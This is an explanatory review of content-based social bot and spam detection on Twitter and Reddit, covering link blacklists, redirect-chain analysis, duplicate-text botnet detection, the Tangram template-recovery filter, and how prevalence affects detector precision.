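# Detecting social bots from what they post: links, templates, learned posting habits and LSTM classifiers

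## What posts can reveal about automated accounts

A social bot is a social media account whose posts come from software rather than a person. The software may simply post the time of day, or it may try to pass as a voter with opinions. Bot detection tries to distinguish these accounts from the ones people run. Content-based detection uses the posts and the data attached to them, such as the time of posting, the app used or the number of replies, but not who follows whom. Researchers built the best-known detectors of this kind between about 2010 and 2018, on Twitter and Facebook as they were then. Their error rates therefore describe the bots of that time, though the reasoning behind the detectors has held up better.

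### Bots, spam accounts and hijacked accounts

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as an account that is wholly or partly automated. It uses automation alone because automation is an objective criterion, while intent and human likeness are more subjective. By this definition, @big_ben_clock, a Twitter account that imitated the London bell every hour, is as much a bot as an account that pushes fake news, although the word is an accusation in everyday use. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) uses @big_ben_clock as its example of the simplest type of bot, which doesn't try to mislead anyone.

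A spam account is one that its operator opened to send unwanted messages. The security literature also calls it a fake, fraudulent or "sybil" account. Software usually runs it, but a person can too. A compromised account belonged to a real person or organisation until an attacker took it over, for instance by phishing for the password. A campaign is a set of related messages that one operator sends through many accounts, which can include both spam and compromised accounts.

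The distinction between fake and compromised accounts matters most when a platform has to act. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) point out in *COMPA* that a platform can delete a fake account without hurting any legitimate user, but must notify the owner of a compromised account and have them reset their password. In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) examined 8.7 billion tweets that 168 million Twitter users posted between January and October 2013, and found about 14 million hijacked accounts and nearly 5 million fraudulent ones. Deleting every account that sent spam would have removed almost three victims' accounts for every spammer's. Although the median hijacking lasted one day, 21% of the victims never came back after Twitter recovered their accounts.

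Harmless bots should be left alone, but detectors give little help in identifying them. In *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*, Ng and Carley (2025) sort bots into fifteen personas and argue that each has good and bad uses. For example, an "announcer" bot's periodic, templated posts can carry earthquake alerts or disinformation. They say current algorithms recognise automation reliably but do not separate helpful bots from harmful ones. An account's purpose can also change. They cite bots that began as food accounts and later called for violence during the conflict over Kashmir.

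### The bots that Reddit users recognise

The most detailed recent picture of what automated accounts do comes from Reddit, a site of topical communities called subreddits. Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated posts, and two public projects collect these votes. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) retrieved the complete archived posting histories of all 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes. They described each account by 23 measures, including how evenly it posts around the clock, how closely its replies copy the post above, how varied its vocabulary is and which subjects it covers. They then used a clustering algorithm to group accounts with similar values.

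The clustering produced 18 types of bot. Some are defined by subject, such as technology and programming, gaming, politics and public affairs, entertainment, relationships, or adult content. Others are defined by function, such as bots that enforce a community's rules and utility bots that convert units and send reminders. Conversational bots are a separate type, and many of those active around 2020 were copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each trained on one subreddit and set up to talk to the others. The types are not sharply separated, scoring 0.245 on the usual measure of cluster separation, where 1 is the maximum.

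AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, has commented more than 600 million times since July 2015. It is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the dataset combined, so Sun and colleagues left it out of most of their analyses. The other bots have been declining since early 2022, more than a year before Reddit began charging for access to its data interface, but none of the 18 types has disappeared.

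This does not show that automation has declined, because a bot enters the dataset only if people notice it and vote on it ten times. Malicious bots may delete their accounts before that, and a bot that everyone takes for a person gets no votes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly capture long-lived, benevolent bots and that language models may have made others harder to recognise. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), permitted automated accounts on Reddit carry an "[App]" label on their profiles from 31 March 2026. Where developers comply, the label identifies the easy cases, which leaves detectors to find the accounts whose operators want to hide them.

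### Four kinds of evidence in a post

Thomas and colleagues quote two tweets from their data in which the senders celebrate earning money that week by filling in surveys, $171.50 in one and $106.03 in the other. The tweets also differ in the spelling of "awesome", a couple of other words, and the shortened link at the end. A detector could examine this pair in four ways, each based on a different assumption about the operator. It could follow the links. It could check whether the two texts are the same sentence with the details changed. It could compare each tweet with the account's earlier posts, which might never have mentioned surveys. Or a neural network trained on enough spam could flag the tweets from their phrasing alone.

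Detecting bots by their links depends on the operator needing to send readers to a website, such as a phishing page or a shop. Much commercial spam does this, but Egele and colleagues found scam campaigns whose messages contained no link and asked victims to call a telephone number. An operator who only wants to spread a rumour does not need a link either.

Similar wording across posts can reveal an operator who sends in bulk and reuses text. Thomas and colleagues remove links, digits and punctuation from tweets, split the rest into overlapping three-letter pieces, and aim to group tweets that share at least 80% of their combined pieces. Spam generated from a template, a fixed sequence of slots that software fills with varying words, tends to form a recognisable group. So does a lot of innocent text, such as birthday wishes and the notifications that popular apps post for their users, so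 similarity has to be combined with another sign of malice.

Checking whether an account has departed from its past behavior works only if the account has a genuine owner with settled habits and the attacker does not copy them. The detector builds a behavioral profile from earlier messages (usual hours, language, apps, linked sites) and gives each new message an anomaly score based on its distance from that profile. The method does not work for an account that has been a bot since it opened, because the profile describes the bot's own behavior. Even for accounts with a genuine owner, Thomas and colleagues object that people travel, install new apps and lose interest for a while, and that maintaining a separate model for every account takes a lot of resources on a large platform.

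A classifier can learn word patterns from labelled examples, so nobody has to specify what spam looks like. One such classifier is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what came before. This approach assumes that the next operator's bots will write like those in the training data. Cresci and colleagues explain that this is risky because every botnet, a group of bots under one controller, has peculiarities that come from how its maker built it. A classifier that learns these peculiarities can score almost perfectly on held-back examples of the same botnet and then miss a different one. The labels it learns from are also open to dispute.

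All four are easier to evade because each looks at only one facet of behaviour, so the operator has only that facet to disguise. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) attributes this weakness to any single-facet detector, whether it looks at text, profile or network.

### Judging a message, an account or a campaign

A platform can use posts to decide whether to block one message, suspend an account, or attribute a thousand messages to a common sender. Most published detectors judge accounts, pooling many posts from each. Cresci describes how judging accounts individually became harder. In an experiment he reports, social media users who looked at accounts one at a time recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Researchers responded by looking for coordination across groups, which can expose bots that seem ordinary individually. These methods miss small groups of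 loosely coordinated bots, which leave too little evidence, and can mistake a crowd of very disciplined human supporters for automated accounts.

Methods that look for shared links or templates also need a group of similar posts. On 23 April 2013, attackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce an explosion at the White House, and the US stock market briefly fell by about 1%. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2015) observe in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* that the attack consisted of one message without a link. There was no campaign to find, and the account was genuine.

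The meaning of an error rate also depends on whether the detector classifies messages or accounts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages and its errors are independent, a person who posts a hundred times a month has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that month. In practice, the errors are concentrated among people with unusual habits, so their risk is higher and the average user's is lower.

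### Text and the follower network

The main alternative to analyzing what accounts post is analyzing their follower network. The classic version of this method assumes that fake accounts have many ties to each other and few to real people, because real people ignore strangers. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) reports a Facebook experiment that undermines this assumption. More than 20% of legitimate users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and more than 60% accepted them from accounts with at least one contact in common. Network ties are an even weaker signal for compromised accounts, because the attacker inherits a real person's friends.

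There is still a serious case for relying on the network instead of posts. In *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025) argue that language models now let bots easily produce human-like text and profile data. Their method uses only the pattern of follows around an account and the labels of its neighbours, and it outperformed earlier techniques on four public benchmarks.

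Platforms can see IP addresses and past changes to profiles and friend lists, but outside researchers have trouble getting this data. Egele and colleagues wanted both kinds for their detector and couldn't obtain either. On Reddit, paid access since July 2023 has made even posts harder to collect at scale, and Hutchinson reported in August 2026 that the site was also restricting access for people who do not log in (*Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). An outside researcher often has only an archive of posts and their timestamps to work with.

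### Reading the error rates

Researchers score a detector by comparing its results with ground truth, the labels they take as correct. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of actual bots that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are actually bots. The same measures apply to detecting spam messages.

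Most detectors give each account a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also mislabels more humans. AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of bots caught against the share of humans mislabeled, and it equals the chance that a randomly picked bot scores higher than a randomly picked human. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if two bots score 0.9 and 0.4 and two humans score 0.6 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in three of the four possible bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

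Neither AUC nor the two rates depend on how common bots are. Precision does, heavily. If *b* is the share of bots among all accounts, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Here is a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans, let loose on 10,000 accounts:

| | 10% are bots | 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
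| Bots | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bots flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Humans | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Humans flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 950 / 1,400 = 68% | 95 / 590 = 16% |

Both columns describe the same detector, but in the second, five of every six accounts it flags belong to people. To reach 90% precision there with the same true positive rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst type of error because a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer.

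Real detectors have done worse than this imaginary one. The 2022 survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* quotes a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11% for a detector that Onur Varol and colleagues published in 2017. The same team estimated that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. With those error rates, the detector's precision would be about 37% if 9% of accounts were bots and about 51% if 15% were.

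The table suggests that even an accurate detector can greatly overestimate how many bots there are, although the survey treats reported accuracies above 80%, and often above 90%, as grounds for trusting published estimates. In the right-hand column, the detector classifies 95% of accounts correctly, yet it flags 5.9% of them when only 1% are bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) calls such estimates circular. Botometer, a widely used detector of Twitter bots, needs an assumed share of bots to turn its score into a probability (its makers chose 15%), but that share is what the studies set out to measure. Anyone who knows both error rates for the population in question can in principle subtract the expected false alarms, but a small error in those rates can change the result substantially. If the true false positive rate in the example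 were 4% instead of 5%, the same 5.9% of flagged accounts would imply that 2% were bots, and if it were 6%, the implied share would be negative.

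## Link checks: blacklists, redirects and shared shortened addresses

A detector can check where a link leads without interpreting the message around it. The quickest check is to look up the address on a list of known bad ones. Spammers often shorten their addresses, so the detector may have to expand the link and follow several redirects to reach a page. It can then examine that page, or look for other accounts whose links end in the same place. Each step catches some links that the earlier ones miss, but most take more time.

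### Looking up the address

A blacklist is a list of web addresses or whole domains known for phishing, malware or spam. One example is Google Safe Browsing, which several browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites. A program can keep a local copy of the list that holds a short fingerprint of each address, usually four bytes long. If a link's fingerprint matches, the program requests the full fingerprint from Google to rule out a coincidence. The check is quick, but it only works once somebody has put the address on the list.

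Grier, Thomas and colleagues (2010) measured how long that takes in *@spam*. During one month in early 2010, they followed 25 million links from tweets and repeatedly checked the final pages against Google's list and two lists built from email spam, URIBL and Joewein. About 8% of the links turned up on a list. In a random sample that they inspected by hand, 26% led to spam, so the lists covered only about a third of it. Thomas (2013), a member of the team, gives the delays in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*:

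| Blacklist | Spam tweets posted before the listing | Average delay for those tweets |
|---|---|---|
| URIBL | 73% | 22 days |
| Joewein | 97% | 4 days |
| Google, malware | 92% | 25 days |
| Google, phishing | 98% | 9 days |

People click much sooner than that. In a sample of 20,000 spam links, 80% of the clicks came on the first day and 90% within two days. The Google figures somewhat understate Google's performance, because Twitter was already blocking links on Google's list, so most of the links Google caught in time never entered the data.

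Trend Micro, a security company, disputes the conclusion that blacklists are ineffective, and reports that about 5% of all tweets with links contained malicious or spammy content. But a blacklist can eventually include many bad links and still add them too late. In *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can*, Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro (2019) point out that the 2010 study treated every tweet of a link as a separate event, so late repeats of an old link made the average delay look shorter. Measuring from the first tweet, they found that Google listed many bad addresses within six hours but took at least 20 days to list many others. In one month, 4,930 tweets with links to deceptive sites went out to more than 131 million users.

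Many spam addresses never reach a blacklist. Thomas also studied 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended in 2010 and 2011, mostly for spam, and blacklists had caught only 8% of the addresses he examined. When Egele and colleagues tested COMPA, they checked about 2.4 million links and found only 79 tweets that contained a blacklisted one.

Blacklisting whole domains also blocks innocent pages. URIBL once listed ow.ly, a link-shortening service that spammers abused heavily, and so flagged an ow.ly link to a CNN report on Hurricane Irene (Chu, Widjaja and Wang, 2012, *Detecting Social Spam Campaigns on Twitter*).

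### Expanding the link and following its redirects

A shortening service such as bit.ly gives a long address a short alias and forwards anyone who opens it. If the blacklist contains only the final address, the alias won't match. Spammers can create new aliases for free, and some chain several together. Thomas describes a financial scam whose links passed through is.gd, short.to and bit.ly in turn. Leaving aside delays in blacklisting, 39% of the distinct malware and phishing addresses in the 2010 data got past Twitter's filter because of shorteners, and those addresses accounted for over 98% of the malicious tweets the team identified.

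The remedy is to follow each redirect until an address no longer leads to another. Spammers can interfere with this too. *WARNINGBIRD* (Lee and Kim, 2012) reports that, in a 1% sample of one day's tweets in July 2011, 6,585 accounts posted shortened links that led through blackraybansunglasses.com. That site checked whether each visitor was using an ordinary browser, then sent people to random spam pages and automated crawlers to google.com. A detector that judged the final page would therefore have missed the spam.

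Lee and Kim's system, WarningBird, gets around this by looking at the middle of the chain. An operator can make any number of short links but has to pay for the servers that forward them, and so reuses those servers. WarningBird collects 10,000 tweets with links, follows the redirects, and treats domains on the same IP address as one. In each chain, it then finds the address that occurs most often across the whole batch, ignoring well-known sites. Lee and Kim call this address the entry point. For example, if 300 different bit.ly links all pass through one private server, that server's address occurs 300 times and becomes the entry point, even if the crawler never reaches the spam behind it.

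For each entry point, the system computes twelve measures, including the length of the chain, how many different links lead to the entry point and how many pages it leads to, and how close together the accounts' creation dates are. A logistic regression then classifies the address by adding up the measures with learned weights and converting the sum into a probability. Blacklists missed too many of the bad sites to serve as ground truth, so Lee and Kim labelled an address malicious if it came from accounts that Twitter had suspended.

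They report 93.1% accuracy on the month after the training period, with 3.7% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. A program that called every address harmless would have been more accurate, at 95.4%, because only 4,421 of the 96,309 addresses tested were labelled malicious. The three reported figures add up to 100%, so both error rates are shares of all the addresses tested. The 3.2% that were false negatives therefore amount to about 70% of the malicious addresses.

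Some of the apparent errors come from the labels, since Twitter had not yet suspended every spammer. Lee and Kim later followed up 14,905 accounts that WarningBird had flagged in live use. Twitter had suspended 9,250 of them by late October 2011, and Lee and Kim inspected 500 of the others by hand and found 320 that looked suspicious. That implies a precision of about 86% for accounts, but precision does not measure how many spammers the system missed. Spammers could also evade WarningBird by forwarding visitors with JavaScript, which its crawler could not run, or by paying for more servers.

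### Examining the landing page

Monarch, which Grier, Ma and colleagues (2011) presented in *Design and Evaluation of a Real-Time URL Spam Filtering Service*, opens each link in a real browser, with JavaScript and plugins running. It records the redirects, the text and links on the page, any pop-up windows, every other address the page loads material from, and the servers' locations. It then applies a logistic regression to this data. Training started from about 50 million features, most of them words or fragments of addresses, and a penalty on large weights reduced all but 98,900 weights to zero.

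On a test set that was half spam, Monarch had a true positive rate of 82.4% and a false positive rate of 0.87%. If 8% of links are spam, as the blacklists suggested in 2010, these rates give a precision of about 89%. But Thomas estimates that Twitter would have needed to check 15.3 million links a day, even after skipping 200 trusted domains. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.87% would produce about 120,000 false alarms a day.

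Opening pages is slow. Monarch took a median of 5.5 seconds per link, nearly all of it spent waiting for the network. With 20 rented machines collecting data, it could process 638,000 links a day for about $1,600 a month. Thomas estimated that covering all of Twitter would cost $22,751 a month, or roughly $50 per million links. A large platform could easily afford this, but it would be harder for an outside research group. WarningBird, which only followed redirects, could not keep up with all of Twitter either.

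Monarch also needed separate training for each platform's spam. When its developers trained it on email spam and tested it on Twitter spam, it missed 98.9%. Its accuracy declined over a few weeks unless they kept retraining it. An operator could also show it a harmless blog post and replace the text after the check.

These tests counted a Twitter link as spam if the page loaded anything from a blacklisted address. In over 40% of cases, the only blacklisted item was something like an image or a script, and some of the pages were popular news sites carrying a bad advertisement. A detector that flags people for sharing those pages is detecting a problem with the advertising and may be flagging genuine users.

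### Grouping accounts by destination

Links can also show which accounts work together. Grier and colleagues grouped accounts that had spam links in common into a single campaign. One campaign promised people more Twitter followers to steal their passwords. It involved 21,284 accounts and 1,120 different addresses, which led to 12 domains, and 88% of the accounts appeared to be compromised. If two spammers use the same hijacked account, this method can mistake their campaigns for one.

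Chu and colleagues grouped tweets by the final address their links led to, whether or not it was blacklisted. They started with 50 million tweets from early 2011 and kept the 8 million that had links, assuming that tweets without links were not spam. That assumption excludes the telephone scams that Egele and colleagues found, and it works poorly for current bots because posts written by language models rarely contain links.

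Thousands of unconnected people may link to the same news story, so a shared destination is weak evidence of spam. Chu and colleagues therefore looked at how each group of accounts that shared a destination behaved. The number of accounts divided by the number of tweets averaged 0.86 for legitimate groups, where most people post a link once, and 0.45 for spam campaigns, which reuse their accounts. Regular timing was another sign of spam. They trained a random forest, which classifies by majority vote among decision trees, on 744 spam campaigns and 580 legitimate groups, all hand-labelled. It missed 6.6% of the spam campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the legitimate groups. Blacklists alone missed 29.0% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

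Part of the improvement comes from catching campaigns that advertise a harmless website in a spammy way, which no blacklist would catch. Such campaigns can be very large. Three of the five biggest that Thomas found among suspended accounts sent people to ordinary products on Amazon and earned a commission on the sales. But the error rates are probably lower than they would be in practice, because Chu and colleagues used blacklists, repeated text and signs of automation to label the groups, and then gave the classifier much the same information. They also chose mainly large groups, which are easier to judge.

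### Finding accounts that keep posting the same tweets

Chen and Subramanian (2018) wanted to avoid labelling altogether. The system in *An Unsupervised Approach to Detect Spam Campaigns that Use Botnets on Twitter* looks for groups of accounts that post the same texts with shortened links over a long period. It works as follows:

1. Collect live tweets that contain links from a chosen shortening service. The system did this daily for seven services. It also watched for any unfamiliar domain that entered the 15 most common in tweets within an hour, and collected tweets linking to that domain as well.
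2. Put accounts that posted an identical text into a group, and keep only groups of at least 20 accounts.
3. Download the 200 most recent tweets from every account in the group.
4. Make a set *C* of all the tweets that appear in the histories of at least three accounts.
5. Flag an account as a bot if at least 60% of its recent tweets belong to *C*.

If *T*(*a*) is the set of recent tweets from account *a*, the last condition is

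|*T*(*a*) ∩ *C*| / |*T*(*a*)| ≥ 0.6.

Checking each account's history helps the system avoid flagging people who happen to post the same thing as a bot. Someone who copies a popular joke once has one shared tweet out of 200, or 0.5%. An account that takes 150 of its 200 tweets from a shared pool scores 75%, and the system flags it. Chen and Subramanian had no labelled accounts to set the thresholds with, so they raised each threshold until raising it further barely changed the number of accounts flagged.

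The system uses shortened links only to decide which tweets to look at. It flags accounts for repeated text, then examines where their links lead. It opens the most frequent link in a browser and checks whether the page redirects to a different site and whether the domain looks innocent unless one enters the full address. For example, vidisp.review on its own led to Google, while the longer addresses in the tweets led to spam. Finally, the system looks up the email address used to register each bad domain. Between September and November 2017, it traced 11,048 botnets, with 185,922 accounts, to 848 email addresses.

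Over two months of daily measurements, bots consistently produced 10% to 50% of the tweets with links from the seven shortening services. In an earlier sample, they made up 2.4% to 7.9% of the accounts using the same services. The 10% to 50% range applies only to tweets with these shortened links, not to all tweets, and some of the services attract automation. For example, dlvr.it exists to post a website's new articles to social media automatically.

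It is also a count of what the method flagged, and Chen and Subramanian could check that only indirectly. First, they looked at how many of the flagged accounts Twitter later suspended. These are the results for five of the nine services in the earlier sample:

| Shortening service | Accounts flagged as bots | Flagged accounts suspended by 25 September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| bit.ly | 2.4% | 8.9% |
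| ow.ly | 3.2% | 48.4% |
| viid.me | 5.0% | 63.6% |
| dlvr.it | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| ln.is | 23.1% | 1.5% |

Across all nine samples, Twitter had suspended only about 9% of the flagged accounts. Chen and Subramanian also compared their results with BotOrNot, since renamed Botometer. Its average scores for the flagged groups ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means a bot. In five of the nine samples, more than half the scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives little indication either way. They take this as a weakness of judging accounts one at a time, but it could equally mean that some of the flagged accounts were people. Neither comparison gives a false positive rate, which would require a set of accounts known to be genuine.

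Four closely studied groups show why the suspension figures are hard to interpret. In one, the system flagged 1,238 of 1,243 accounts, all promoting domains that contained the word "savingzev". One person had registered the most popular of these domains the day before the tweets began. Twitter later suspended 96% of the flagged accounts, and 83% of those in a similar group that used .club addresses.

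It suspended none from the other two groups, because those accounts belonged to real people. The owners in one group had signed up for an app called twitbr, which then posted spam from their accounts. When Chen and Subramanian signed up a test account, it began tweeting malicious links within seconds. In the other group, people had authorised apps to post Arabic prayers for them, and the system flagged 32,591 of the 38,262 accounts. It is defensible to call these accounts bots, since they post automatically, but not to call them spammers. A platform that suspended every account the method flagged would have removed tens of thousands of people for sharing prayers.

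### Legitimate links as cover

A spammer can also hide bad links among good ones. Latah's (2019) review *The Art of Social Bots* calls this the "legitimate URL inclusion attack". It works against any detector that judges an account by its proportion of bad links. If a bot posts nine news stories for every phishing link, only 10% of its links are bad. The news stories also connect the bot to everyone else who shared them, which makes grouping accounts by link destination less reliable.

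A bot could evade Chen and Subramanian's method in two ways. An account escapes the 60% rule if at least 81 of its last 200 tweets are ones that fewer than three accounts in the group have posted, and a bot could reach that number with news links and varied comments. If the system still flagged the account, it would open only the most frequent link, so the bot could misdirect the inspection by posting one harmless address more often than any of its bad ones. Neither trick would hide a phishing link from a system that checks every link, such as Monarch, but checking them all takes more resources.

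### Shared links in recent research

In research from 2025 and 2026, shared links are mostly used as one of several signs of coordination. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) also uses hashtags, similar text, retweeted accounts and images. It connects each account to the links it has posted and looks for pairs of accounts whose links overlap more than expected by chance. Before comparing links, it removes the tracking codes that websites add to addresses, since these can make two links to the same page look different. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes methods that keep shared links, retweets and replies as separate layers of one network, so that accounts can be close in one layer and unconnected in another.

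These methods need a lot of activity. *Israel-Hamas War on X* excludes links shared by fewer than five accounts and accounts that shared fewer than five different links. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) sets both minimums at ten and also requires each account to have at least ten posts with links. A hijacked account that sends one phishing link would therefore be excluded before the analysis began.

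*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts that appear among Japanese posts on X, identifies coordinated accounts by their wording instead of their links. An account qualifies if most of its posts are texts that several accounts have posted and at least one of those accounts has posted more than once. This resembles Chen and Subramanian's test for duplicates, and an operator can defeat both by varying the words.

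## Tangram: recovering spam templates from posts

Varying the words of a spam message defeats a search for exact duplicates, but an operator who sends thousands of messages rarely writes the variations by hand. Software can generate them from a template, which leaves a pattern. *Spam ain't as Diverse as It Seems* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents Tangram, a filter that recovers templates from tweets and blocks any new message that fits one. Tangram classifies messages rather than accounts, so a platform could use it to remove spam from a hijacked account without suspending the owner. It also ignores where links lead, and can catch spam that has no link.

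### How much Twitter spam came from templates

Gao and colleagues collected about 17 million public tweets that 4.2 million users posted between 1 June and 21 July 2011. They took popular hashtags from the website What the Trend and downloaded every public tweet that contained one. In March 2012 they checked which of the accounts Twitter had since suspended. They found 120,386 suspended accounts and labelled all 558,706 tweets from them as spam, about 3.3% of the total. They also read the tweets of 100 suspended accounts picked at random and found only spam.

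About 95% of the spam tweets were unique, so a search for exact copies would have found little. Many of them still had the same meaning, and Gao and colleagues divided the spam into four categories:

| Category | Description | June–July 2011 | January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based | Same meaning, and the messages split into matching parts in the same order | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, but no common way to split the messages | 14.7% | 12.9% |
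| No-content | Hardly any meaningful text | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Other | Everything else | 13.9% | 18.5% |

The figures for January 2012 come from a smaller collection with 46,844 spam tweets. No-content spam had almost vanished by then, possibly because it was easy to block.

In one typical template-based campaign, every tweet consisted of a celebrity's name, a lurid claim and a link, and any name could go with any claim. Paraphrase spam has no such interchangeable parts. Gao and colleagues give the example of "browsing statistics click Celebrity John URL" and "interesting site on Celeb J URL", where "URL" stands for a link. Both use the same celebrity to attract readers, but swapping pieces between them would produce nonsense.

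The researchers never saw the spammers' software, so "template-based" describes how the messages look and what Tangram can recognise. By this definition, a program that filled in a template but shuffled the order of its phrases would have produced paraphrase spam. The sample also leans towards spammers who use trending hashtags, which may make noise seem more common than it was on Twitter generally.

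### Slots, lists and noise

In Gao and colleagues' model, a template is a sequence of slots (*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ), which they call macros. The software fills a dictionary slot with one phrase from a list, such as a list of celebrities. The list may include an empty option, or it may hold just one phrase, which then appears in every message. The software fills a noise slot with something unrelated to the rest of the message, such as random characters, a trending topic or another user's name. Noise makes the messages differ from each other, and a trending topic can also put the spam in front of people who search for that topic. A template must have at least one dictionary slot, but it doesn't need any noise or any fixed phrase.

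If the dictionary slots have lists of *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ phrases, the template can produce *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ different wordings before any noise. Three lists of 20 phrases are enough for 8,000. The templates in the data could be much smaller than that. In the slides for their talk, Gao and colleagues print the one that matched the most spam, 11.1%:

`(I wager|My my ,) you (cannot|ε) (ε|defeat) this . URL .*`

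Vertical bars separate the options, ε is an empty option and `.*` stands for any further text. This template has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 wordings, yet it matched tens of thousands of tweets that were nearly all unique, so most of the variety must have come from the links and the noise after them. Another of the top five templates has one slot with three options and five slots with two, giving 96 wordings. The five templates together matched about a third of the spam.

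### Why Judo failed on tweets

Email spammers had been using templates for years, and Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) had already shown how to recover them in *Botnet Judo*. They ran captured spam bots on isolated machines and intercepted the email the bots tried to send. Their system, Judo, looks for anchors, which are strings of at least six characters that occur in every message in the same order. It then works out what the operator's software puts between them.

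The difficulty is knowing whether Judo has seen the whole list of options for a slot. Suppose it has seen several phrases in *m* messages, and the rarest one appeared in a share *f* of them. If the list had one more phrase that was at least as common as the rarest, the probability of never having seen it would be at most

(1 − *f* / (1 + *f*))^*m*.

If this is below 1%, Judo treats the list as complete and accepts only those phrases. Otherwise it splits the text at any punctuation marks and repeats the test on the pieces. Any piece that still fails becomes a wildcard, which accepts any string of the right kind of characters. For example, if the rarest of three brand names appears in a quarter of the messages, the formula gives 0.8^*m*, which is 41% after four messages and first falls below 1% after 21.

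After learning from 1,000 emails generated from any one of the link-carrying templates of Storm, a large spam botnet, Judo recognised every later message from the same template. In another test, it learned from one bot's spam and filtered spam from other bots in the same botnet. It missed less than 1% of the spam in most settings, and its patterns matched almost nothing in a collection of over a million legitimate emails.

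In *Towards Online Spam Filtering in Social Networks*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2012) expected Judo to do equally well on social networks if the training examples covered every campaign. Two years later, Gao and colleagues tried it on the 2011 tweets, where it caught 35.9% of the spam and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the legitimate tweets.

Judo assumes that every message contains some fixed text and that all the messages in a batch come from the same template. Twitter spam can violate both assumptions. Gao and colleagues attribute Judo's trouble with Twitter spam to both problems, but their own results suggest that mixed batches hurt it more. At least four of the five most productive templates contain fixed text long enough to serve as an anchor, such as "are groveling for this". The celebrity campaign has no such text apart from the link.

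A bot farm supplies Judo with messages from a known botnet, and its designers assumed that new templates would usually arrive one at a time. A platform receives messages from all its spammers at once, so a batch can contain several campaigns. The only anchors are then strings that all the campaigns share, and "http://" is long enough to qualify. The resulting pattern can match far too much, or have so little content that Judo discards it as unsafe. Judo caught 35.9% of the spam with batches of 10 messages, but only 10.6% with batches of 20, which are more likely to be mixed. The experiment therefore shows that Judo doesn't suit a platform's message stream, not that it performs badly on the bot-farm messages it was designed for.

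### How Tangram builds a template

Tangram compares each incoming message with the templates it has and blocks any match. The rest go to an auxiliary filter, which can be any existing spam detector. If that filter flags a message, Tangram keeps a copy in a buffer. Once the buffer holds 1,000 messages, Tangram searches them for new templates. It starts with no templates, so it depends on the auxiliary filter for its first examples.

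For the experiments, Gao and colleagues used the filter from the 2012 paper. It clusters messages by their overlapping pieces of text, much as Thomas and colleagues did, and also groups messages with the same link. On Twitter, a decision tree then classifies each cluster using four measures taken from the posts (the cluster's size, the average time between its messages, the number of links per message and the number of different links) and a fifth, the number of accounts the senders follow.

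The 1,000 messages in the buffer usually belong to several campaigns, so Tangram has to separate them. It links any two messages that share four consecutive words and treats each chain of linked messages as a cluster. Messages at opposite ends of a chain may have no phrase in common, so Tangram doesn't need an anchor. The researchers chose four words after testing different values on 10,000 spam tweets. With three words, 42% of the spam ended up in a single cluster, on subjects from Lady Gaga to Apple products. With five or more, campaigns were split across clusters, and 9 of the 20 largest clusters should have been merged with others.

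Tangram also has to ignore the noise. If it treated a trending topic as part of the template, the template would miss the next message, which might mention a different one. Noise words tend to be popular individually but don't belong together. Tangram captures this by counting how often words and pairs of words occur in a large set of tweets. For two neighbouring words *a* and *b* it computes

freq(*ab*)² / (freq(*a*) × freq(*b*)).

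This is the share of *a*'s occurrences that come just before *b*, multiplied by the share of *b*'s occurrences that come just after *a*. If "Lady" occurs 1,000 times, "Gaga" 800 times and "Lady Gaga" 780 times, the result is 0.78 × 0.975 = 0.76. If "iPhone" occurs 5,000 times and "Gaga iPhone" only twice, the result is 0.000001, which suggests someone has strung together unrelated popular terms.

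Tangram computes this measure for each word with its left and right neighbours. It also uses the word's frequency and whether it is capitalised, a number, a hashtag or a mention of a user. Tangram then marks each word as noise or not with a conditional random field, a model that takes neighbouring labels into account when it labels a word. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 tweets they had labelled by hand, and it labelled 92% of the words in test tweets correctly. If the errors were independent, it would get every word right in only 43% of ten-word tweets, so later steps have to work even when some words are mislabelled.

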